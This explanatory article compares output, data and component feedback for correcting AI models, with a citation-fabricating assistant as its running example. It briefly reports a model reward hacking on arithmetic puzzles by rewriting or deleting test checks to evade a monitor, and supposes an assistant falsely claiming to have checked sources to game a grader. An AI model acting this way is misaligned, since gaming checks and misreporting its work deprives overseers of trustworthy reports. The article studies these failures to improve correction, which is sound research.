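# Where scarce expert effort does the most good in correcting an AI model: outputs, training data or internal components

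## The three places where an expert can correct a model

An AI model that behaves wrongly often needs correction from someone who knows its subject, such as a physician for a model that reads scans or a lawyer for one that drafts contracts. These experts have little time. They can spend it judging which of the model's outputs are good or bad, repairing the training data (the examples the model learned from), or opening up the model and judging the internal components that produce the fault. Each option has its own methods and largely its own research literature, so it is hard to tell which one makes the best use of an expert budget. Here, "expert budget" means the total expert time available for the correction, measured in minutes or hours rather than labels.

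### How a model learns and computes

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as an answer. Training is the process that sets the parameters. In the simplest case every training example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer that a person or some other source gives as correct, and a loss function L measures how far the model's output lies from that label. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

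θ̂ = the θ in Θ that gives the smallest sum of L(x, y; θ) over all (x, y) in D

D is the dataset, θ is the set of parameters, and Θ is the range of values they may take during training. A computer approaches the minimum in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

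Developers first train a language model this way on ordinary text, where the label is the next word. In later training, which shapes the model's behaviour, the label is more often a human preference between two answers. Since nobody can read every answer, developers commonly use these preferences to train a reward model, a separate model whose scores stand in for human judgements during training.

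A model passes its input through many layers to produce an output. A component is any internal part that researchers can examine or change separately. Components include neurons, which each compute a single number, attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and modules added to a finished model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in the model's internal activity. These directions are called features, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as factual accuracy, from the internal activity. Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average.

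Many faults begin in training, which lowers the loss by whatever means the data allow. The model may learn to rely on a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the developers did not want it to use. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) gives the example of a popular collection of newsgroup posts for training topic classifiers, in which some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic because of its writers' habits. A classifier can score well on those posts by counting punctuation, but it will then do badly on other texts.

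### An assistant that makes up citations

A hypothetical research assistant answers questions well but cites papers that do not exist. This fault is common in real models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers, without web search. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

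Correcting the assistant takes more than lowering that number. The correction has to remove the fault, even on inputs that played no part in the correction, and preserve the assistant's other abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Topaz and colleagues point out that declining is the right response when a model cannot support a reference, but the user is still left without one, and a score that counts only fabrications doesn't measure this.

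A corrected fault can also return in another form. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles where it could earn reward by cheating. A monitor, here a fixed rule rather than a person, flagged one way of cheating, which was to replace the test of the answer with a test that always passes. When each flag reduced the model's reward, that trick disappeared. The model instead learned to delete a constraint from the test, which it did on about 26% of attempts. A check for the flagged trick alone would have missed this.

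To correct the invented citations through output feedback, the expert would read the assistant's answers, look up the references and mark each as real or made up. The expert might also choose the better of two answers or write a critique. Further training then uses these judgements, directly or through a reward model. The expert doesn't need to know how the model works inside, but the task is harder than it sounds. Among the references in the biomedical study that identified a real paper, only 51.7% of the author lists that the researchers could evaluate were right; typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. An expert who checked only titles would miss these errors. The assistant can also produce an unlimited number of answers, so it matters which ones the expert sees. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items a human should label next.

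Data feedback targets the training examples that taught the model the habit. Suppose the people who compared answers for the training set tended to prefer those with neat references, and nobody looked the references up. Text that looks like a reference then becomes a spurious cue for quality. The expert could remove these examples, relabel them, give them less weight, or add examples of good answers that state they have no source. The hard part is finding the misleading examples in a very large dataset. Influence functions can help by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

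For component feedback, the expert would judge the internal parts that are active when the assistant invents a paper and decide which to remove, weaken or strengthen. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generate references, checked each field automatically (two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels), and searched about 1.77 million neurons for those whose activity predicted an error. For titles, the search kept 224 neurons. Switching these off raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off neurons at random lowered it to 59.9%. Switching off the neurons that predicted errors in author names raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%, but lowered the share of correct titles to 69.1%. The test covered only ten topics and two citation styles, and a statistical procedure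 chose which neurons to switch off, without an expert examining them. It does show that the parts of a model that contribute to invented citations can be found and edited, and that editing one of them can damage a related ability.

### What selects, what the expert judges and what changes

The terms output, data and component feedback refer to what the expert judges. They don't specify how items are selected for the expert or what the developer changes afterwards. Papers often use a single term for selection, judgement and change. "Interpretability-based correction", for instance, can mean that someone used the model's internal activity to select items, that a person assessed internal components, or that someone edited those components.

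Several frameworks separate the steps involved in correcting a model. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish selecting a target, measuring a human reaction to it, translating that reaction into a usable value, and updating the model. Translation is easy to overlook. A click on a button needs almost none, but a remark such as "that journal sounds wrong" has to become a number before it can enter training. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni record for fifteen studies what explanation people saw, what form their feedback took and what the developers then updated. In one of these studies, crowdworkers saw which words had most influenced ten of a text classifier's predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The developers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the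 classifier. They repeated this process for three rounds in total, and the classifier did better on new text after each one. The workers were responding to explanations of the model's outputs, but the developers used their feedback to change the training data. In four of the fifteen studies, the feedback was simulated.

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues give the clearest account of the last step, the change. Feedback can turn the dataset D into D′, the loss function L into L′, or the parameter space Θ into Θ′. In their example, a public official reviews a model that predicts which project proposals will get funding, and asks that a larger population always raise a proposal's chances. The developer can add or remove data points until the data show this pattern, add a term to the loss that penalises violations, or restrict the search to parameters that cannot violate the rule. These three updates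 are technically different but sometimes lead to the same model. The developer has the same options for the demand that the assistant cite nothing it cannot support. The three updates also do not correspond one to one with the three kinds of feedback. In active learning, for example, an expert may label an output, and the labelled output then joins the dataset.

In several recent methods, selection, judgement and change fall in different places. *KA2L* (2026) describes a form of active learning that uses probes on a language model's internal states to select data for people to label. The selection signal, meaning the score that determines which outputs, training examples or components the expert sees first, is internal, while the feedback is on data. Ward and colleagues used judgements of outputs to change components. Besides testing the penalty, they added two sets of neurons to the model.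 Unflagged attempts updated both sets, flagged attempts updated only one, and the researchers switched that one off after training. Cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero. This is a case of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines as applying masks to gradients so that labels on the data determine which part of the network learns from which example. The monitor's yes-or-no verdict was the same as in the penalty experiment, but here it determined which neurons each attempt updated.

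*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) separates the steps most fully. Its pipeline uses groups of sparse autoencoder features to find the concepts that distinguish the answers people preferred from those they rejected. A user then looks at a concept, with examples, and decides whether the model should learn it. If not, the developer can filter the data, subtract a score for the concept from the reward, shift the model's internal activity during training, or add a temporary prompt that accounts for the concept so that the model need not absorb it. The researchers tried all four methods on traits they had planted in the training data, including cheerfulness and overconfidence. The judgement that the trait was unwanted was the same each time, but filtering single words and word fragments out of the data worked less well than the other methods on traits that spread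 through a whole answer.

When a method that involves a model's internals beats ordinary labelling, the improvement may come entirely from better selection or a better update, not from the expert's judgement of a component. A fair comparison would vary one of these three factors and hold the other two fixed. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which kind of update suits which task.

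### The return on an expert budget

A simple formula makes the options comparable:

gain = ((T − S) / t) × q × v

T is the total expert time, and S is the part spent on setup, such as learning an interface or agreeing on what counts as an invented reference. One judgement takes time t, so the fraction is the number of judgements that fit into the available time. The chance that a judgement is both right and relevant is q. A judgement can be right but irrelevant if, for example, an expert correctly identifies a bad training example that had nothing to do with the fault. The average improvement from a right and relevant judgement is v, measured, for example, in percentage points fewer invented references on new questions, after subtracting any damage to other abilities.

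A wrong judgement can do harm, but the formula treats it only as wasted time. If the average harm is h, q × v becomes q × v − (1 − q) × h. This probably matters most when a single decision, such as removing a component, affects every answer the model gives. Even sound judgements can do harm in combination. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that repairs to individual predictions may together make the model worse overall.

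As the work goes on, v also changes. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, studied the rule of always labelling the item with the highest net benefit per unit of cost. They proved the rule optimal under four conditions, one of which is that an item's benefit does not depend on when it is labelled. They concede that it usually does. Once a person has labelled one of several similar items, the model has probably learned what it needed from the group. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) illustrates this with three patients. Alice and Bob have nearly identical records and Carol's are different. A method that scores patients one at a time may choose Alice and Bob, although Bob adds almost nothing once Alice's outcome is known.

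Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, proved that a standard measure of what labels reveal about a model's parameters behaves in this way. For any set A of labelled points and two further points y₁ and y₂,

f(A ∪ {y₁}) + f(A ∪ {y₂}) ≥ f(A ∪ {y₁, y₂}) + f(A)

The inequality can be rearranged to show that y₁ adds at least as much to A alone as it does once y₂ has been added. This property is called submodularity. For the citation fault, it implies that the fiftieth invented cardiology title is worth much less than the first, and that the expert would do better to move on to something different, such as author names. Chen, Quan and colleagues found that probes that detected errors well in one field of a reference did little better than chance on the others. An option with quick judgements can therefore lose its lead as the budget grows if those judgements soon become redundant.

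Most studies report labels or rounds of feedback and leave t out. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues object that this ignores how much effort each kind of feedback takes to collect. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of human corrections in image segmentation, similarly argues that an equal number of correction rounds does not show that the total effort was equal, and that the time people spend inspecting an image should be counted.

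Computing time should be counted separately from expert time, because the two have no fixed rate of exchange and a combined total would hide which is scarce. *KA2L* reports a one-time set-up of about 25 hours on a graphics processor and a saving of roughly half the later cost of annotation and fine-tuning, which is worthwhile wherever annotators are expensive. Selecting examples can also take more computation than it saves. In the simulations of *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), choosing examples by their gradients is never worthwhile on a small computing budget, because it takes more computation than a full pass of training. It can be worthwhile when the model being trained is much larger than the model that selects the examples. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), gives the general rule that computationally heavy selection is worthwhile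 only if the computation is spread over enough later training.

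## The case for outputs: choosing which answers to judge

An invented reference does harm when someone reads and believes it, so the most direct way to correct the citation assistant is to judge its answers. The setup time S is short because the expert doesn't need to know anything about the model's internals. Judging answers also keeps q high, because the expert is judging the fault itself rather than a training example or component suspected of causing it. A verdict that a paper does not exist also stays true if the developer later changes the training method or replaces the model.

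The case for outputs is weakest on v, the improvement per judgement. Judging most answers would improve the assistant only a little, and the expert has time to judge perhaps a few hundred, so the case depends heavily on whether an algorithm can pick out the answers most worth judging.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and information

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule, sends the expert the items on which the model's prediction is least certain. If a classifier gives the possible labels of an item the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, from highest to lowest, two common scores are

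entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

margin = p₁ − p₂

At each step the algorithm scores every unlabelled item, shows the expert the one with the highest entropy or the smallest margin, and retrains the model on the answer. With two labels, both scores select the item closest to 50:50, but with three they can select different items. For example, an item with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a smaller margin than one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, but its entropy is lower (1.07 bits against 1.37).

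A model may predict 50% because it has seen too few similar items, or because the item is a genuine toss-up. Disagreement sampling is meant to distinguish the two cases. The developer trains several models on the same labels, with different random starting values, and the algorithm picks the item on which their predictions differ most. If five models all predict 50%, another label will probably change little. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but either label would be evidence against some of the models.

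Experts often compare two answers instead of scoring one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistics for this case. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the probability p of an expert preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

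A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum, r(y) = η·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numerical features of the answer and η is the list of weights to estimate from the expert's choices. If Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features, one comparison contributes the information matrix

I = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes predictable. The product Δφ Δφᵀ records which features the comparison tests, and how strongly. The matrices of all the judged pairs add up to a total M, and the inverse of M approximates the uncertainty in the weights. The D-optimal rule picks the pairs that make the determinant of M, or equivalently its logarithm, as large as possible, which amounts to shrinking the overall uncertainty in all the weights together. One further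 pair raises log det M by

log(1 + p(1 − p) Δφᵀ M⁻¹ Δφ)

so a contrast that the expert has already judged many times adds little.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model for the citation assistant uses only two features, whether an answer is long and whether it admits to having no source. The expert has judged 40 pairs that differed only in length and 12 that differed only in the admission. The next pair can be of either kind.

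| | Length pair | Admission pair |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgements | 40 | 12 |
| Estimated reward difference | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Predicted chance of preferring the long answer, or the admission | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Entropy | 0.998 bits | 0.527 bits |
| Increase in log det M | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Estimate plus or minus two standard errors | −0.53 to 0.73 | 0.22 to 3.78 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the length pair, where the prediction is close to 50%. The D-optimal rule picks the admission pair because its weight, estimated from 12 judgements, is less precise.

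Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal selection wastes labels in cases like this. The whole range for the admission pair lies above zero, so the expert's preference is already clear, and further labels would only refine the estimate of its strength. They measure each pair's remaining uncertainty as half the width of its range minus the size of the estimated difference. That gives 0.53 for the length pair and −0.22 for the admission pair, so their rule also picks the length pair.

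They prove that the saving can be large. Their example has d unrelated comparisons, all with a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. A rule based only on the width of the ranges needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps returning to comparisons it has already settled. The remaining-uncertainty rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

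Zhao and Jun also give a second, more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee that depends on the particular problem and not only on its size. The main quantity in it is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (zᵀθ*)²]

Here z is the feature difference of a pair, λ gives the share of labels that each pair receives, H(λ) is the information matrix for those shares, and zᵀθ* is the pair's true reward difference. The fraction divides the variance of the estimated difference by the square of the true one, so it is largest for pairs with imprecise estimates and small true differences. With a probability that the user sets in advance, the algorithm identifies the preferred answer in every pair and uses a number of labels whose leading term grows with ρ*. A lower bound shows that no equally reliable method can reduce that term by more than a constant factor, which depends on how large the reward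 differences can be.

Trying to get every pair right can waste expert effort, though. If the estimate for the length pair in the table stayed at 0.1, its range would exclude zero only after about 1,600 judgements, and the expert would have learned only that length barely matters. No number of labels can settle an exact tie, and Zhao and Jun assume that ties don't occur. Unanswerable items raise the same problem. If the assistant cites a conference volume that no library holds, the expert can only guess, so the prediction stays near 50% and uncertainty sampling keeps selecting similar items. Disagreement sampling gives some protection, since models trained on many such guesses should all settle near 50%.

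### Near-ties or clear contrasts

Zhao and Jun tested the remaining-uncertainty rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices about which of two answers was more helpful or harmless. They used these recorded choices in place of an expert's, in batches of 50. They trained only the reward model's final weights, on top of a small frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons the rule selected predicted held-out choices better than those trained using five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well at first but then stalled, and uncertainty sampling nearly caught up with the rule after a slow start. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the rule's lead over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some confidence intervals included zero.

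Uncertainty sampling failed badly on their artificial data. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were hard, and these all tested nearly the same contrast. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on them and left the estimates for many easy pairs imprecise. Even with 20,000 labels, it did much worse than the other methods, including random selection.

A larger experiment is evidence against choosing near-ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks, which shared one frozen language model, estimated the reward of every answer, and the differences between their estimates gave a measure of disagreement. A selection rule then picked two answers per prompt. Another language model acted as the expert and scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. After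 each batch, the researchers retrained the ensemble on the new judgments.

To compare the rules, the researchers fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting set of pairs. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on each set. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column is the mean of four benchmarks. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in that column, and below 0.02 in the reward-model column, as noise.

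| Rule | Pair it selects | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers with high estimated reward | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One answer with high and one with low estimated reward | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in reward | 0.120 | 0.339 |
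| DeltaQwen | A large and a small model's answers, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, selecting the most uncertain comparison did worse than random choice, and for reward models the two did equally well. The two rules that favored a clear contrast between answers, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, did much better. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 pairs from random or uncertainty-based selection. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the complete dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the result to noise in close comparisons, which give a less clean training signal than pairs where one answer is clearly better.

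This conflicts less with Zhao and Jun's results than it appears to. Zhao and Jun chose among stored pairs and measured how many preferences a simple reward model got right, so the model had to judge close pairs correctly. Melikidze and colleagues could build contrasting pairs from 30 answers, and mainly wanted a better language model. An expert correcting the assistant's behaviour is closer to Melikidze and colleagues' situation, while one building an automatic grader that must tell a good reference from a nearly good one is closer to Zhao and Jun's.

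The last row of the table counts against the case for experts. The best fine-tuning result came from pairing the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assuming, without anyone judging them, that the larger model's answer was better. But the same method produced the worst reward model in the comparison, and its fine-tuning results dropped sharply under two other training algorithms.

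Preference variance is another rule that favours contrast, but it selects prompts and not pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several answers to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the preference probability p for each pair, and take the variance of p. Every pair counts in both orders, so the average of p is ½ and the variance is the average of (p − ½)². It ranges from 0, when all the answers are equally good, to 0.25. They prove that

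size of the training gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on the model and the length of the answers. A prompt with almost no variance can therefore change the model only slightly. The bound does not guarantee that a prompt with high variance changes it much, or for the better.

In their tests, the advantage over random choice varied. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the half of the UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 34.9% for a random half. A Mistral model scored 31.2% against 31.0% with the same prompts, and 32.5% against 29.1% with prompts from Chatbot Arena. Training on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave 34.3%, higher than the 32.5% from the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in that test as human, but Melikidze and colleagues list UltraFeedback among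 the datasets in which a model scored the answers.

Selecting prompts by preference variance is nearly the reverse of uncertainty sampling, since (p − ½)² is largest where entropy is smallest. It selects prompts on which a reward model can already predict most of the verdicts. These prompts make efficient training data, but they are less clearly a good use of an expert, whose judgement adds most where the prediction is wrong. If the reward model scores a neat invented reference above an honest admission, the predicted gap may be large, and there is no way to tell from the score that it is in the wrong direction. A clear difference is probably quicker to judge than a near-tie, which would be a practical advantage of contrast-seeking rules, but none of these experiments measured it.

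### Whether the expert's answer would change a decision

All of these rules aim at a better model. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, consider experts who review a deployed model's decisions, and argue that better prediction is then the wrong target. An expert may know a great deal that the model does not, but in their view the review has value only if it changes what somebody does. They define the value of one expert answer as its boundary regret:

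boundary regret = V(b′) − (expected reward of action a under b′)

Here a is the best action given the model's own probabilities, b′ is the set of probabilities after the expert answers, and V(b′) is the expected reward of the best action under b′. The regret is zero unless some other action has become better than a. They prove that the average regret over the expert's possible answers equals the value of consulting the expert.

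Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to a finding on an X-ray, and a radiologist's reading would either lower it to 10% (one chance in three) or raise it to 40% (two chances in three). If a correct "yes" and a correct "no" each earn 1 point and errors earn nothing, "no" is the better answer whenever the probability is below 50%. Neither reading would change the answer, so the consultation is worth nothing. If a correct "yes" earns 5 points instead, "yes" is the better answer whenever the probability is above one in six. A reading of 10% would then switch the answer to "no" and raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9 points. Because that reading has a one-in-three chance, the consultation is worth about 0.13 points on average.

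The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using an existing classifier and five radiologists' stored readings for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. For each radiologist, the majority reading of the other four served as the truth. Each selection policy ranked the cases without using the radiologist's reading, and the radiologist then reviewed the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. With equal rewards for both kinds of correct answer and a 5% budget, ranking by expected boundary regret gained 0.0459 points per case over no review, while random selection gained 0.0184. At 50%, the gains were 0.3325 and 0.2022. The relative advantage over random selection was largest at the smallest budget.

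Uncertainty sampling did well here too. Ranking by entropy gained 0.0395 at the 5% budget, more than twice the gain from random selection. Ranking by how much the reading would improve the prediction gained only 0.0209. When a correct "yes" earned five times as much, entropy was less useful because it still favoured cases with a probability near 50%, while the decision switched from "no" to "yes" near one in six. Ranking cases by how close they were to that threshold did almost as well as boundary regret at budgets up to 20%, and slightly better at 50%.

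As a negative control, Shah and colleagues made a correct "no" worth five times as much, which moved the threshold to 5/6. The classifier's probabilities were seldom near that value. The readings were as informative as before, but no policy gained more than about 0.003 points at any budget. Even where the reader and model disagreed most, 97.4% of cases had an estimated boundary regret of zero.

The experiment tested review rather than correction of the model, since each reading affected only the decision on its own case and nobody retrained the classifier. A label that changes no decision today can still improve a model's predictions on later cases if the model is trained on it. Boundary regret is therefore better suited to checking the assistant's references before they reach users than to building a training set. The score also requires a forecast of what the expert will say, which the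 researchers fitted on the same readers' other readings. Collecting such readings would be part of the setup time S.

### Sharing a budget across several tasks

Before choosing individual answers, an expert may have to divide the budget between tasks, such as checking titles, author lists and dates. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this division for the problem of estimating an average in each task from cheap AI predictions and a few human labels. If task q has importance w, cost per label c, and a variance A that remains in the human answers after the best use of the AI's predictions, the ideal number of labels is

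n proportional to √(w × A / c)

If two tasks are equally important and equally costly to label but have A = 4 and A = 1, the harder one should receive twice as many labels. Giving each task 10 labels leaves a total error variance of 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.5. Giving the harder task 12 and the easier one 6 leaves the same variance with 18 labels instead of 20, a saving of only 10% despite the fourfold difference in difficulty.

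Nobody knows A in advance, so the method of Ye and colleagues estimates it from the labels as they arrive. It also adds an allowance for uncertainty, which keeps it from assigning too few labels to a task that looked easy by chance. In simulations it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%, even though the hardest question had about ten times the remaining variance of the easiest. The method measures error but does not correct a model. For the citation assistant, it could show with modest effort which field of a reference is least reliable, but the survey results suggest that an expert would lose little by dividing the checks evenly.

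### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling misses errors that a model makes confidently. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for attempts that match the correct answer or, where none is available, its own most common answer. Models trained only on these majority answers improved at first, then collapsed as wrong majorities reinforced themselves. When the researchers masked the wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

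A wrong majority can distort the advantages that this training uses to update the model. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by the distance between the advantages computed with the true answer and those computed with the majority answer, which they call the corrective advantage gap. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and one is right. The majority answer then reverses the sign of every advantage, and the gap takes its largest possible value, 5.7, although the entropy of the answers is only 0.54 bits. Now suppose four attempts share one wrong answer, two share another and two are right. The entropy is 1.5 bits, so uncertainty sampling would choose this question over the first, although its gap is smaller, at 5.0. If all eight attempts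 agree on a wrong answer, their rewards are equal to one another with or without the label, so the model learns nothing from the correction under this form of training.

Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing which 20% of the problems to label. They used stored correct answers in place of an expert. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

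| Labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Selecting problems by entropy did worse than random choice at two of the three model sizes, and neither rule did much better than having no labels. CARE, the researchers' own method, came within about one point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs are the model's internal activity, the spread of its answers and their length. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right. The second predicts the gap for the doubtful problems. CARE selects the problems with the largest predicted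 gaps for labelling and drops the other doubtful ones from training.

Better selection explains only part of this result. CARE beat even the rule that used the true gap. That rule kept all the unlabelled majority answers in training, so much of CARE's advantage must come from discarding or down-weighting doubtful answers. Selection still contributed, since performance fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the second classifier with random choice.

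Disagreement sampling can also miss confident mistakes, because models trained on the same labels may share the same error. Boundary regret has a similar weakness because it starts from the model's own probabilities. When Shah and colleagues distorted those probabilities in a simulation, some distortions produced scores that favored review in about half of the cases where review was worthless. A simple safeguard is to use part of the budget to check a random sample of the model's confident answers. If 2% of them contain an invented reference, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one. This takes a lot of expert time, because at that rate the expert has to look up an average of 50 answers for each invented reference found.

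## The case for outputs: written feedback that trains an automatic grader

The second argument for judging outputs is that the reasons an expert gives may matter more than which answers the expert sees. An expert who looks up a reference usually learns more than whether it exists. The paper may be real but some names later in the citation's author list may be invented, or the citation may be correct but the paper may not support the claim. These details are lost if the expert records only "real" or "invented", but the expert can include them in a written critique. A language model can learn from a limited number of critiques what the expert looks for, then grade many answers that the expert never reads. This automatic grader is a kind of reward model, and it often writes its own assessment before giving a score or preference.

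### What a verdict leaves out

A preference between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. A written critique has no such limit, and an expert can use it to show where the error is, which requirement the answer broke and how to fix it.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes this advantage precise. Feedback leaves a lot open if two theories of what the expert wants both fit it but can still predict very different rewards for a new answer. The paper's measure, the transfer eluder dimension, is small when each piece of feedback rules out many such disagreements. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this measure to argue that learning from critiques that reveal the reward is no harder than learning from the reward itself. Learning from yes-or-no rewards when only one answer is right,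 by contrast, can become exponentially harder as the answer gets longer. But real critiques may be vague or wrong. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models can learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, and conclude that it remains unclear when written feedback reduces the number of samples needed.

A grader trained only on verdicts can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second, but it praised the emoji and clear labels and gave none of the expert's four reasons, while o3 gave three. Training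 that checks only the final choice would reward both models equally.

### Training, stopping and asking again

Ye and Benton, in a study from May 2026, built a complete training loop around critiques:

1. The expert critiques and scores a first batch of the model's outputs.
2. The developer uses this feedback to instruct or fine-tune a weaker language model as the grader.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn high scores from the grader.
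4. When quality by the expert's standard begins to fall, the developer stops training, collects expert feedback on fresh outputs and updates the grader. Training then resumes.

The fourth step addresses over-optimisation, in which the grader's scores keep rising while true quality falls. A grader for the citation assistant might learn from critiques to favour answers that mention checking sources. The assistant could then earn high scores by claiming to have checked sources it never opened. The first batch of critiques would not cover such false claims if the assistant had not yet made any.

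Ye and Benton report their results as performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the quality the model reaches, as scored by the expert, s₀ is the quality without expert feedback, and s₁ is the quality when the expert supervises training directly. If s₀ were 50 and s₁ were 70, a method that reached 66 would recover 80% of the gap.

In the first of two settings, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, one that a researcher could finish in about a week. Each expert wrote a detailed critique before giving a score from 0 to 100.

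The prompt-based methods did not change the grader's parameters. In one, a language model compared the expert's assessments with the weak grader's and wrote a scoring guide to bring them closer together. In another, the grader's prompt included examples of the expert's grading. The fine-tuning methods changed the grader's parameters, and the main version trained it to reproduce the expert's full critique, including both the reasoning about the score and the score.

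| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Up to 35% of the gap, 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | – |
| Fine-tuned to full recovery | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

For Haiku, the prompt-based methods generally did no better than a grader with the default prompt and no expert feedback, so it is unclear how much of the 35% came from the expert's feedback.

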